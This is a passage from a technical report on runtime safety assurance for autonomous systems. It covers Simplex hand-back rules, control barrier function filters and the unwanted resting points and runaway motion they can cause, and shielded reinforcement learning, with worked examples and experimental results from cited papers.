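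Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimates of its position and speed are accurate within known bounds. In their case study, the obstacles were also fixed and known in advance, and there was no wind. When designers know the largest possible error, they can add it to the margin. For example, an error of up to 5 metres raises the car's takeover distance from 27 to 32 metres. But if a sensor fails, its error may exceed any bound the designers chose.

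### The hand-back rule

If a monitor returns control as soon as the nominal controller passes the usual test again, the system stays safe in a perfect model but can use up its margin. Suppose the fallback takes over on the dry road at 26 metres, which would let the car stop 1 metre short of the obstacle. After 1.3 seconds the car is moving at 9.6 m/s and is 6.76 metres away. The test requires only 6.72 metres at this speed, so the monitor returns control. The nominal controller holds the speed for one period, the test fails, and the fallback brakes again, stopping the car 4 centimetres short of the obstacle instead of 1 metre.

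With other controllers, control can pass back and forth many times. Designers therefore usually make the condition for returning control to the nominal controller stricter than the condition for letting it continue. Desai and colleagues define a smaller, safer region from which no command can take the system out of the safe region within two periods. The nominal controller regains control only when the system is inside this smaller region. The drone's battery fallback lands it when the charge might soon be too low for a landing, and the nominal controller regains control only when the charge is above 85 per cent.

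In one set of flights, the drone completed a course in 10 seconds under the nominal controller alone, but that controller could cause collisions. The drone took 24 seconds under the fallback alone and 14 seconds when control switched between the two. Returning control to the nominal controller therefore recovered most of the lost time.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a waiting time to keep the fallback in control long enough to stabilise the system before the monitor returns control. Designers calculate this time from a model, so control may return too early if the real system settles more slowly than the model predicts.

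Slagel and colleagues extended NASA's framework to cover returning control to the nominal controller, which the first version left unresolved. Engineers must also prove that the nominal controller is allowed to continue whenever the fallback's stopping condition is met. A second theorem shows that at least one run gets back to that point, but not that every run does, so it does not rule out a fallback that stays in control indefinitely.

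A blocking monitor that checks each command separately needs no rule for handing control back, because the nominal controller never loses it. But if the monitor shuts the controller down after a violation, somebody must decide when it may restart.

### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

Instead of verifying the fallback in advance, a monitor can check what the fallback intends to do each time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed a monitor that always keeps one verified plan in reserve. At each step:

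1. The nominal controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan, or calculates every state it could lead to if there are disturbances.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. That is the command the nominal controller wanted.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the plan it already has.

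A plan is permanently safe if it keeps the system safe while it runs and afterwards, with its last command repeated forever. An example is a plan for a car to pull over and stop. The proof is again by induction. The monitor starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so neither controller can make it carry out an unsafe command.

With this design, the fallback policy no longer has to be right in advance, because a faulty one only makes the monitor reject more plans. The rule and the model become more important, because the monitor uses them to check every plan. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the check needs an accurate model, but point out that traditional control theory needs one too. On the wet road, their monitor would approve a plan to brake from 25 metres, and the car would crash as before.

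In one of two simulations that tested the design, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots arrived without a collision. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, and the required minimum was 1.7.

In the other, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, which Mehmood and colleagues applied to larger groups. The table compares these networks with and without a monitor that required a separation of 1,500 feet.

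| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone violated even the 500-foot limit that defines a near collision. With four, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours, while the monitor let them fly closer to the direct route by using up the spare separation. The 15 aircraft came within half a foot of the required 1,500-foot minimum, so a small error in the model could have led them to violate it, although they would still have been far outside the 500-foot limit.

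The monitor can allow for such errors if it has time to calculate all the possible states. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, this calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds. For the aircraft, the monitor simulated a single predicted course, and the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft.

"Permanently safe" also has a narrower meaning than it seems to, because the model doesn't include fuel. The first stored plan for the aircraft was to fly in circles forever, but the 16 variables that describe each aircraft cover only its motion, engine thrust and low-level controls.

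In the run with 15 aircraft, the group flew something like a roundabout, which Mehmood and colleagues had neither programmed nor expected. Every step passed the separation check, but that check did not cover whether a pilot or air traffic controller could have predicted the manoeuvre.

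## What new motion can a control barrier function filter create?

A control barrier function filter corrects each nominal command just enough to keep the system inside a safe set, rather than handing over to a fallback controller. If the model is exact, the system never leaves that set. However, the filtered system may stop permanently short of its target, circle an obstacle forever or move away without limit, even when the nominal controller alone would reach the target from every starting point.

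### How the filter computes a command

Suppose the state x of the system changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command and k(x) is the command that the nominal controller proposes. The designers describe the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

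The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. The α on the right is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ah, where a is the gain. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. If some command satisfies the inequality in every safe state, h is a control barrier function. The barrier certificate in the previous section tested one fixed fallback controller, whereas a control barrier function only requires that a suitable command exists.

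Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter sends the one nearest to k(x). To find it, the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. The cost is ‖u − k(x)‖² in a distance measure G, which sets how heavily a change in each part of the command counts. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the solution in closed form. Let

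η = ∇h · (f + gk) + α(h)

be the margin by which the nominal command meets the inequality. If η is at least 0, the nominal command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends

u = k − η · G⁻¹gᵀ∇h / (∇hᵀgG⁻¹gᵀ∇h).

Since η is negative here, the correction pushes the system in a direction that raises h, just enough to make the two sides of the inequality equal.

The safety argument is short. With α(h) = ah, the filter guarantees dh/dt ≥ −ah, and therefore

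h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−at).

If h is positive at the start, it stays positive. Like the Simplex proof, this argument assumes a safe starting state and a correct model. It also assumes that the actuators can deliver any command the filter sends, and that the filter corrects the command continuously.

### A robot and a disc

A robot moves in a plane, and its command is its velocity. The nominal controller sends the velocity −x, so the robot heads straight for the origin and slows down as it gets closer. A disc of radius 1 metre with its centre at (3, 0) is in the way. Let h be the robot's distance from the rim, and let n be the direction from the disc's centre to the robot. The inequality becomes

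n · u ≥ −ah,

which means that the robot may approach the disc at no more than a times its distance from the rim. With a = 1, a robot at (5, 0) is 1 metre from the rim. The nominal controller proposes 5 metres per second towards the disc, and the filter reduces this to 1.

Off the axis, the filter also changes the robot's direction. At the point (3.6, 0.8) on the rim, it replaces the nominal velocity (−3.6, −0.8) with (−1.92, 1.44), so the robot moves up and around the disc instead of down towards the axis.

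Let θ be the robot's angle around the disc, measured from the point (4, 0). On the rim, the filtered robot moves according to

dθ/dt = 3 sin θ.

At θ = 0 the robot stands still. The nominal controller does not have this resting point, which is a saddle that attracts the robot along the axis but repels it along the rim. A robot that arrives exactly on the axis therefore stops at (4, 0) and stays there. One that is 0.01 radians off slides around the rim for about 1.9 seconds, then leaves it at an angle of about 110 degrees and continues to the origin. Even a robot a millionth of a radian off escapes in about 5 seconds.

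A blocking monitor could instead set the velocity to zero, which is a no-op for this robot. It would freeze every robot whose path meets the disc, because the nominal controller would keep proposing the same forbidden velocity. The disc spans about 39 degrees as seen from the origin, so the monitor would freeze about 11 per cent of robots that approach from random directions far away. The filter gets nearly all of them to the origin.

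A control barrier function filter can send a robot to places where it would not otherwise have gone. Suppose a robot starts at (6, 0.1) and heads for the origin along a line that stays within 0.1 metres of the x-axis. A blocking monitor stops it near (4, 0.07). A filter with a high gain lets it slide up the edge of the unsafe region and pass close to (3, 1). If a person is standing at (3, 1.2), the filter steers the robot within about 0.2 metres of them. The quadratic program measures the distance between commands, and a small change in command can lead to a very different path. The barrier function h does not account for the person, so the filter treats the detour as safe.

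### When unwanted resting points appear

Mestres and colleagues assume that the nominal controller alone brings the system to the origin from every starting point. They prove that the filter adds a resting point at x* exactly when, for some negative number δ,

h(x*) = 0 and f(x*) + g(x*)k(x*) = δ · g(x*)G(x*)⁻¹g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*).

The first part follows from the filter's inequality. When the filter corrects a command, h changes at exactly the rate −α(h). At a resting point h does not change, so α(h) must be zero, which happens only on the boundary. For the robot, the second part means that the nominal velocity points straight at the obstacle. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which in this case is the entire velocity.

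The nominal velocity −x is parallel to n at two points on the disc's rim. At (4, 0) it points into the disc, so δ = −4 and the robot has a resting point there. At (2, 0) it points away from the disc, so δ is positive and the robot keeps moving.

A filter can create a new stable resting point even when there is no obstacle. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is a round room of radius 3.16 centred at (0, 2). The nominal controller reaches the origin from everywhere, but on some routes it first swings outwards. At (3, 3), a point on the wall, it commands the velocity (9, 3), which points straight at the wall. With the filter, (3, 3) becomes a stable resting point that attracts every robot that comes close enough. These robots stay at the wall forever, whereas without the filter they would have passed through the wall's position and come back.

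In the plane, they can also count the resting points, provided that each is either stable or a saddle:

- Around a single bounded obstacle, the number of unwanted resting points is odd, with one more saddle than stable points.
- In a bounded, connected safe set such as the room, the number is even, and half of them are saddles.

The disc therefore has at least one unwanted resting point, and in the best case it has only one, which is a saddle. Mestres and colleagues cite an older topological result that no continuous controller, whether or not it uses a barrier function, can both avoid a bounded obstacle and reach the target from every safe starting point.

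Resting points can also form a continuous line. In another of their examples, every point on a one-unit-long straight stretch of the boundary is a resting point, whichever stabilising linear controller is used.

### Cycles and runaway motion

In the plane, a sufficiently large gain rules out endless cycles, and every bounded trajectory ends at a resting point. Mestres and colleagues give a counterexample in three dimensions. The obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the nominal system spirals towards the origin. The filtered system can circle on the ball's surface forever, on a ring of radius 0.92, once every 6.3 seconds. This cycle exists for every α and every h that describes the same ball. The ring repels neighbouring states on the surface, so a small disturbance ends the circling, but a disturbance towards the inside of the ring sends the system to a stable resting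 point at (3, 0, 0).

A filter can also drive a system away from its target without limit. Suppose a cart's target is at position 0 and its work area ends at 1 metre. The cart's position is p, its outward speed is v, and the command is its acceleration. The designers want the cart to slow down near the edge, so they write the rule p + v ≤ 1. Somebody mistypes the sign, and the rule becomes p − v ≤ 1, or

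v ≥ p − 1.

The rule now requires a minimum outward speed that increases with distance. Suppose a push leaves the cart at 2 metres, moving outwards at 1 metre per second. The nominal controller would brake and return to the target. Under the mistyped rule, braking is a violation, so the filter accelerates the cart outwards. The further the cart goes, the faster it has to move:

p(t) = 1 + eᵗ.

| What the monitor does | Position after 5 seconds | Speed after 5 seconds |
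|---|---|---|
| Sets the acceleration to zero | 7 m | 1 m/s |
| Sends the nearest permitted command | 149 m | 148 m/s |

The filter obeys the rule throughout, while the blocking monitor breaks it from the start. Mestres and colleagues prove that rules of this kind exist for every linear system with fewer independent commands than state variables. From some starting points, the system's state grows without bound under any controller that obeys such a rule.

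### Linear systems with a single linear rule

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows how to detect such behaviour in advance when the system is linear and the boundary of the safe set is flat. The system follows dx/dt = A₀x while the filter is inactive and dx/dt = Ãx + b while the filter is correcting commands, where Ã is a different matrix and b is a constant vector. Whether the behaviour occurs depends on the eigenvalues of Ã. If Ã has a positive real eigenvalue λ, deviations in some direction grow like e^(λt).

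- If Ã has a positive real eigenvalue, some trajectories run away.
- If Ã is invertible, the target is the only resting point exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is even.
- If all eigenvalues of Ã have negative real parts and the product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue, every trajectory converges to the target exponentially.

For the mistyped rule, the eigenvalues of Ã are 1 and −a. One is positive, so trajectories can diverge. There is also an unwanted resting point at p = 1, v = 0. When a system has only one command, as the cart does, the first two results do not depend on the nominal controller, the gain or the distance measure, so retuning the filter can't fix the mistyped rule.

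The conditions do not settle every case. If Ã has a pair of complex eigenvalues with positive real parts, the system may converge or diverge, and the paper includes a simulation of each outcome. It also refers to an example in which each mode is stable on its own but the switched system does not always return to its target.

The same paper covers rules that the command affects only indirectly. When the first cart in this report approaches a wall, its acceleration changes its speed at once but its distance d only later. Designers then apply the barrier inequality twice, with one gain for each step. For a cart moving towards the wall at speed v, this gives

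acceleration ≤ a₁a₂d − (a₁ + a₂)v.

Suppose the cart coasts at 3 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 4.5 metres to stop. With both gains equal to 1, the filter starts braking 6 metres from the wall, which is early enough. With both gains equal to 2, it starts braking at 3 metres, and the cart hits the wall at 1.7 m/s or more. The proof still holds for the second pair of gains, but only if the motor can brake as hard as the filter commands.

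Designers can avoid this by including the braking limit in h. If they use h = 2bd − v², which is the earlier barrier certificate with its sign reversed, the filter never needs to brake harder than the rate b to keep the cart safe.

### Which choices matter

A filter's designers must specify h, the gain, the model and the distance measure, but only some of these choices change where the unwanted resting points are.

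| Choice | Does it move the unwanted resting points? |
|---|---|
| The formula for h, if the boundary stays the same | No |
| The gain, or the whole function α | No |
| The position and shape of the boundary | Yes |
| The model, f and g | Yes |
| The distance measure G | Yes, if there are at least two independent commands |
| The nominal controller | Yes |

The gain also does not change the stability of these points. It determines how early the filter intervenes and how fast the system approaches the boundary.

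The disc example shows how much the distance measure and the nominal controller matter. Suppose the designers want to discourage swerving, so they weight changes in sideways velocity, along the second axis, seven times as heavily as changes in forward velocity.

| Nominal velocity | Sideways weight | Resting points on the rim |
|---|---|---|
| (−x₁, −x₂) | 1 | Saddle at (4, 0) |
| (−x₁, −x₂) | 7 | Stable point at (4, 0), saddles at (3.5, ±0.87) |
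| (−5x₁, −x₂) | 1 | Saddle at (4, 0) |
| (−x₁, −5x₂) | 1 | Stable point at (4, 0), saddles at (3.75, ±0.66) |

In the second row, every robot that reaches the rim between the two saddles slides to (4, 0) and stays there. With a high gain, the filter then traps robots approaching from about 28 of the 39 degrees that meet the disc. The designers changed only one weight, but the filter lost most of its advantage over a monitor that sets the velocity to zero.

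The nominal controllers in the last two rows correct one coordinate at rate 1 and the other at rate 5. Both reach the origin without a filter, but adding the filter makes robots get stuck under one of them. Mestres and colleagues prove a general version of this result for planar systems with a disc-shaped obstacle and a separate command for each direction: for any two negative real eigenvalues, some nominal controller with those eigenvalues produces a stable unwanted resting point, and another produces only a saddle. Engineers who replace the nominal controller can keep the safety proof, but they therefore have to check again whether the system reaches its target.

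### What model error does to the guarantee

All these results assume an exact model. Suppose the robot is a boat, and a current that the model leaves out carries it towards the disc at 0.2 metres per second. The filter then guarantees only

dh/dt ≥ −ah − 0.2,

so h can fall as low as −0.2/a. With a = 2, the boat can enter the disc by up to 10 centimetres. If it arrives on the axis, it comes to rest at (3.9, 0), inside the region that the filter was supposed to keep it out of. A monitor that set the velocity to zero would do worse, because the boat would drift on into the disc at 0.2 metres per second. The filter keeps pushing back after the boat has crossed the rim, because α(h) is negative there.

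If the designers know the largest possible current, they can restore the guarantee by adding it to the inequality:

n · u ≥ −ah + 0.2.

If the real current is 0.3 metres per second, the boat can still enter the disc by up to 5 centimetres. A higher gain also reduces the error, but only if the filter runs often enough. With a gain of 20, the filter allows the boat to approach the rim at 20 times its remaining distance per second. If the filter corrects only every 0.1 seconds, the boat can travel twice that distance before the next correction and end up inside the disc.

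Some errors do not affect safety. If the robot always moves 50 per cent faster than commanded, it can approach the rim at up to 1.5ah instead of ah, but this limit is still zero at the rim. Other errors grow in a way that adjusting the gain cannot limit. If the cart's brakes slow it at less than the rate b assumed in h = 2bd − v², the cart can leave the safe set even under full braking, as the car with the Simplex fallback did on the wet road.

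If a sensor misplaces the disc by half a metre, the filter protects the wrong circle, and the robot can enter the real disc by up to half a metre. If the sensor reports a disc that doesn't exist, the filter steers the robot around it, through whatever is beside it.

### Remedies and their limits

An early idea was to build progress towards the target into the quadratic program by requiring a control Lyapunov function V to decrease. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. This decrease can conflict with the barrier inequality, so the program may violate the decrease requirement for a penalty. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that such a program can still trap a robot behind a disc-shaped obstacle. In their simulation, a robot that started at (4, 4), far from the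 obstacle, never reached the target at the origin.

The robot gets stuck where the gradients of V and h line up, so Reis and colleagues let the program rotate V whenever the robot nears the boundary. In their simulations, the robot no longer got stuck. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that the method merely assumes that its enlarged program always has a solution. They also show that programs with a Lyapunov requirement can create resting points in the interior of the safe set, which the plain filter cannot. Their own modification needs no further assumptions and removes all the unwanted interior points and one type of unwanted boundary point. The remaining boundary points can still stop a system short of its target. They give the example of a spacecraft that avoids every collision but fails to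 dock because its orientation is slightly wrong.

Designers can also choose the safe set to suit the nominal controller. If V decreases everywhere under that controller, and the safe set is all states where V is below some limit, the filter never has to intervene, so it creates no resting points. This works only if the hazards lie outside such a set, so it doesn't work for a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle of the robot's path.

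More often, designers adapt the nominal controller to the filter. For linear systems with a flat boundary, Mestres and colleagues turn their convergence condition into a pair of matrix inequalities that standard software can solve. They tested the condition on a model of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet with a limit on its roll rate. The controller they had designed by a standard method already met the condition, so the filter could enforce the limit without creating unwanted behaviour. The result covers one rule at a time, and they leave simultaneous rules to future work.

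*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) examines filters that apply the barrier inequality as many times as the system has state variables. The filter's gains then determine the system's entire motion while the filter is active. If the nominal controller already produces the same motion, the filter never intervenes. But high gains correspond to strong commands, so matching a filter that intervenes late and sharply can require a nominal controller that also acts late and sharply.

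*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the nominal controller with the filter in place. Before training, one group of simulated robots got stuck at a stable point on the edge of a disc-shaped obstacle. After training, all the robots reached the origin, and their paths suggested that only one unstable resting point remained, which is the best possible result for a linear controller and a disc-shaped obstacle.

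With other obstacles, changing the nominal controller may not be enough. Mestres and colleagues describe a U-shaped obstacle that opens upwards, with the target below it. The system, which has two state variables and one command, can come to rest at a point on the inner wall of the U. This point is stable under every linear controller that would reach the target without the filter. Their argument does not rule out a nonlinear controller that avoids this point.

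## What happens when a shield replaces a learning agent's actions?

A shield lets a learning agent's safe actions through and changes the rest, as a barrier function filter does for a controller. The shield uses a logical rule and a simplified model with finitely many states, whereas the filter uses equations of motion. Changing actions during training also changes what the agent learns, because its rewards then come from actions it did not choose. The agent can keep proposing unsafe actions after training, in which case it needs the shield permanently.

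### Computing a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. Every second, the agent sets the valve to open or closed, trying to learn which water levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new position for at least three seconds.

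They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One part of the rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The computation then has four stages:

1. A program turns the formula into an automaton that tracks whether the run still obeys the rule. For the tank, the automaton has to remember how recently the valve changed position.
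2. The designers supply a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes how the water level can change. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank might do.
3. The program combines both automata into a game. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with any change that the abstraction allows.
4. The program removes every state that breaks the rule. It then removes every state in which each action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until no more states drop out.

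The states that remain form the winning region W. It is the largest set for which

W = {safe states in which some action leads only to states in W}.

The shield allows exactly the actions that can lead only to states in W. If the agent closes the valve when the tank holds 3 litres, the tank could run dry, because the valve must then stay closed for three seconds. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Above 93 litres it forbids opening the valve, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

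Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the agent at least one allowed action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. Both proofs assume that the abstraction is correct.

### Before or after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues call their shield pre-emptive when it sits in front of the agent and masks unsafe actions. Their post-posed shield passes on the agent's action if it can lead only to states in W, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. The basic version chooses this substitute arbitrarily, but always chooses the same one in a given situation. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

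The tank's agent has only two actions, so both placements send the same command. With more actions, the placement matters. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also describe a post-posed shield that receives a ranking of actions from the agent. The shield carries out the first safe action in the ranking and chooses an unlisted action only if every listed one is unsafe.

An invented example shows how the ranking limits new behaviour. A warehouse robot reaches a crossing and goes north with probability 0.6, east with 0.3 and south with 0.1. It never goes west, because it has learned to avoid a new stairwell there. The shield's model omits the stairwell and wrongly treats north as blocked. Whenever the robot prefers north, its second choice is east.

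| Shield | East | South | West, into the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Post-posed, takes the robot's next choice | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Post-posed, picks a safe action at random | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Post-posed, always substitutes west | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The robot has information that the shield's model lacks. With a pre-emptive shield or a ranking, this information still affects the action, because the robot still chooses it. A shield that picks its own replacement relies on the model alone, so a false alarm about one direction sends the robot in another direction, into a danger that the model does not include.

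If the agent ranks every action, the shield never has to pick an unlisted one. A partial ranking needs enough alternatives to include a safe action. If the robot submits only "north" and north is unsafe, the shield can choose west. For an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, a complete ranking gives the same result as masking, and it can likewise lead to actions the agent would never take without the shield.

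Alshiekh and colleagues tested action rankings with a simulated robot in a 15-by-9 grid. The robot had to visit two regions without hitting walls or a moving opponent. It found the best route only when it ranked three actions, rather than proposing one, and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route.

### What the agent learns from a replaced action

Suppose a robot beside a ledge proposes to go east, over the edge, but the shield sends it north instead and it receives a reward of 5. The training program then has to record which action earned the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record the step, shown here with a penalty of 2.

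| Method | What the program records |
|---|---|
| Naive | East earned 5 |
| Adaption penalty | East earned 3 |
| Safe action | North earned 5 |
| Both | East earned 3, and north earned 5 |

With naive recording, the agent has no reason to avoid the ledge. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. During training with the shield, the agent experiences

- T(s, a, s′) if a is safe, and
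- Tᵣ(s, s′) if a is unsafe,

where Tᵣ describes the effect of the replacement. Since Tᵣ does not depend on a, all unsafe actions in a state have the same consequences. If the shield always replaces "east" with "north", the agent learns that both are equally good. Without the shield, it might then choose either one.

With safe-action recording, the agent learns the correct value of going north but nothing about going east. Its estimate for going east stays at its initial value unless experience in similar states changes it.

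A penalty makes "east" less attractive than "north", but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even a punished agent may keep unsafe actions in its final policy, so the shield has to stay active after training. They say the same applies to agents that receive the full reward, because an optimal policy can then include proposing unsafe actions.

An experiment by Krasowski and colleagues shows how strong this dependence can become. They trained agents to keep a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) hovering at a set point, then measured how often the shield still intervened after training. The figures below are for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on a limited set of commands, with a shield that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Rewards closer to zero are better.

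| Method | Steps with an intervention | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2% | −0.13 |
| Adaption penalty | 0% | −0.11 |
| Both | 32% | −0.38 |
| Safe action | 82% | −0.42 |

The agents trained with safe-action recording never left the safe region, but only because the shield overrode four out of five of their commands. PPO assumes that its training data come from the agent's own recent choices, and safe-action recording breaks this assumption. But TD3 can also learn from actions the agent did not choose. Under TD3 with the same kind of shield, safe-action recording gave a slightly better reward than naive recording, and the shield intervened on 7 per cent of steps.

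Naive recording worked better in this experiment than the ledge example suggests. One reason is that the replacement was a random safe action, which is on average worse than the best safe action, so the agent had some incentive to choose for itself. When a fixed failsafe controller supplied the replacement, the same PPO agents with naive recording needed it on 41 per cent of steps. Adding a penalty reduced this to 1 per cent.

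Replacement does not by itself prevent an agent from learning well. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning method that converges without a shield also converges with one, because the shield and the environment together behave like a new environment. The argument requires the shield to choose replacements with the same probabilities throughout training, since otherwise the environment would seem to change. In general, the agent must also observe the shield's state. For example, an agent that sees only the water level can't tell whether the shield will let it close the valve, because that also depends on how long the valve has been open.

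### Actions that pile up at the boundary

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, a shield can also substitute the nearest safe action. This is called projection, and the barrier function filter is one example. Suppose a vehicle can steer up to 10 degrees either way, but only angles up to 4 degrees are currently safe. The agent's proposals are spread evenly between 2 and 10 degrees to the right.

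| Method | Angles that the vehicle steers |
|---|---|
| Projection | Exactly 4° right in 75% of cases, otherwise between 2° and 4° right |
| Random replacement | Anywhere from 4° left to 4° right in 75% of cases, otherwise between 2° and 4° right |
| Masking | Spread evenly between 0.8° and 4° right |

Under projection, three quarters of the agent's experience comes from a single angle at the edge of the safe range, so the agent learns little about the angles inside that range. A fixed failsafe action similarly concentrates experience on that one action. Random replacement explores the safe range more evenly, but in this example it steers the vehicle left 37.5 per cent of the time, even though the agent always chose to steer right.

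The masking in the table uses a formula that Krasowski and colleagues proposed for continuous actions, which rescales the full range to the safe one. Here it multiplies every angle by 0.4. This form of masking is not transparent, because it also changes safe proposals, for example from 3 degrees to 1.2 degrees.

Projection had another drawback in their experiments. It moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, very few remained. Small numerical errors can then leave the optimisation program without a solution. They suggest that future methods project actions to a point some distance inside the safe set.

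### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising the quadrotor, which moved only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times from different random starting points. All three methods used the same set of safe states. Agents never violated a safety limit with any of the three methods, whereas unshielded agents still did at the end of training.

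On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average across the five algorithms and intervened less than the other two methods. But the ranking varied between algorithms, as these results with naive recording show.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, limited set of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

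Each method came first once, but the differences between them were often no larger than the variation between runs. In the last row, the standard deviations were about 0.15.

Penalizing unsafe proposals improved both replacement and projection on average. Shielded agents trained with the penalty earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. The grid robot, by contrast, found the best route only without a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues used a simple constant penalty, and they warn that on other tasks it may need careful tuning or may not work at all.

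These results count against a general preference for masking. Masking leaves the choice to the agent, but it didn't make the agents learn better on average. It can also require more computation, because the shield has to check every action on the list, while replacement needs only one safe action, which a failsafe controller can supply immediately.

The comparison was not quite even, though. For continuous actions, the masking formula works only if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. If the real safe set has another shape, the mask excludes some safe actions too. The tests also didn't include a version of masking with a penalty. More importantly, the model was correct in every run, and the random disturbances stayed within known limits. The experiments therefore measure how well agents learn under a correct shield and provide no evidence about which method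 does less harm when the shield is wrong.

Other studies that Krasowski and colleagues review do not establish a clear ranking either. In a cruise control study, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a study of motion planning for vehicles, the agent reached the goal less often with masking, possibly because it had only three actions to choose from. An energy management study found that a failsafe controller gave better results than random replacement.

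### Training with the shield or adding it later

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared agents that trained under a pre-emptive shield with agents that received a shield only after training. In one task, a car had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The agents with the late shield trained for 12,000 episodes, with a small penalty for safety violations. The average cost per run, where lower is better, was

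- 6,912 for the agent trained under the shield, and
- 11,371 for the agent shielded afterwards, with random choice among the safe replacements.

The shield therefore reduced performance much less when the agent could learn with it, and the first figure is 39 per cent lower. Agents trained under the shield also did better overall in four other tasks, including controlling an oil pump and a voltage converter. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that later conflicts with the shield. In the car example, it might learn to follow at a distance that the shield does not allow. The shield then keeps overriding the agent, which has never learned what to do after an override.

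This finding seems to favour removing actions, but it doesn't contradict the quadrotor results. Krasowski and colleagues kept all their shields active during training, including the ones that replaced actions. Brorholt and colleagues changed both when the agent received the shield and whether the shield removed or replaced actions. Testing these separately would require a third agent, trained from the start under a shield that replaces its actions. Together, the studies suggest that agents should train with the shield they will later use, but they provide less evidence about which kind of shield that should be.

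Brorholt and colleagues also tried to make a shield unnecessary by penalising safety violations during training, with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Higher penalties made the unshielded agents safer but did not guarantee safety. Unshielded agents trained with low penalties had the lowest costs of all, partly because they broke the safety rule.

### Choosing among several safe replacements

When the safety rule allowed several replacement actions, the shield needed another way of choosing among them. Brorholt and colleagues compared four ways for the car whose shield was added after training.

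| Choice among safe actions | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Fewest future interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Lowest expected cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| The agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

The criteria for choosing a replacement action conflict. Choosing for the lowest cost reduced the cost by 5 per cent but led to 29 per cent more interventions. Following the agent's own preference was about 1 per cent worse than choosing at random. (The paper reports this change as an improvement, but its cost figures show the opposite.) The agent had learned its preferences without the shield, so they were a poor guide to what works with it. Rankings are therefore likely to help most when the agent has trained with the shield. Even the best choice of replacement left the cost far above the 6,912 of the agent trained with the shield.

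Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, criticise shields that pick replacements at random or use a fixed fallback controller, because such shields ignore what happens after the replacement. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can also make a robot move back and forth at the edge of the safe region, or leave it stuck there. Their shield simulates the consequences of a replacement first:

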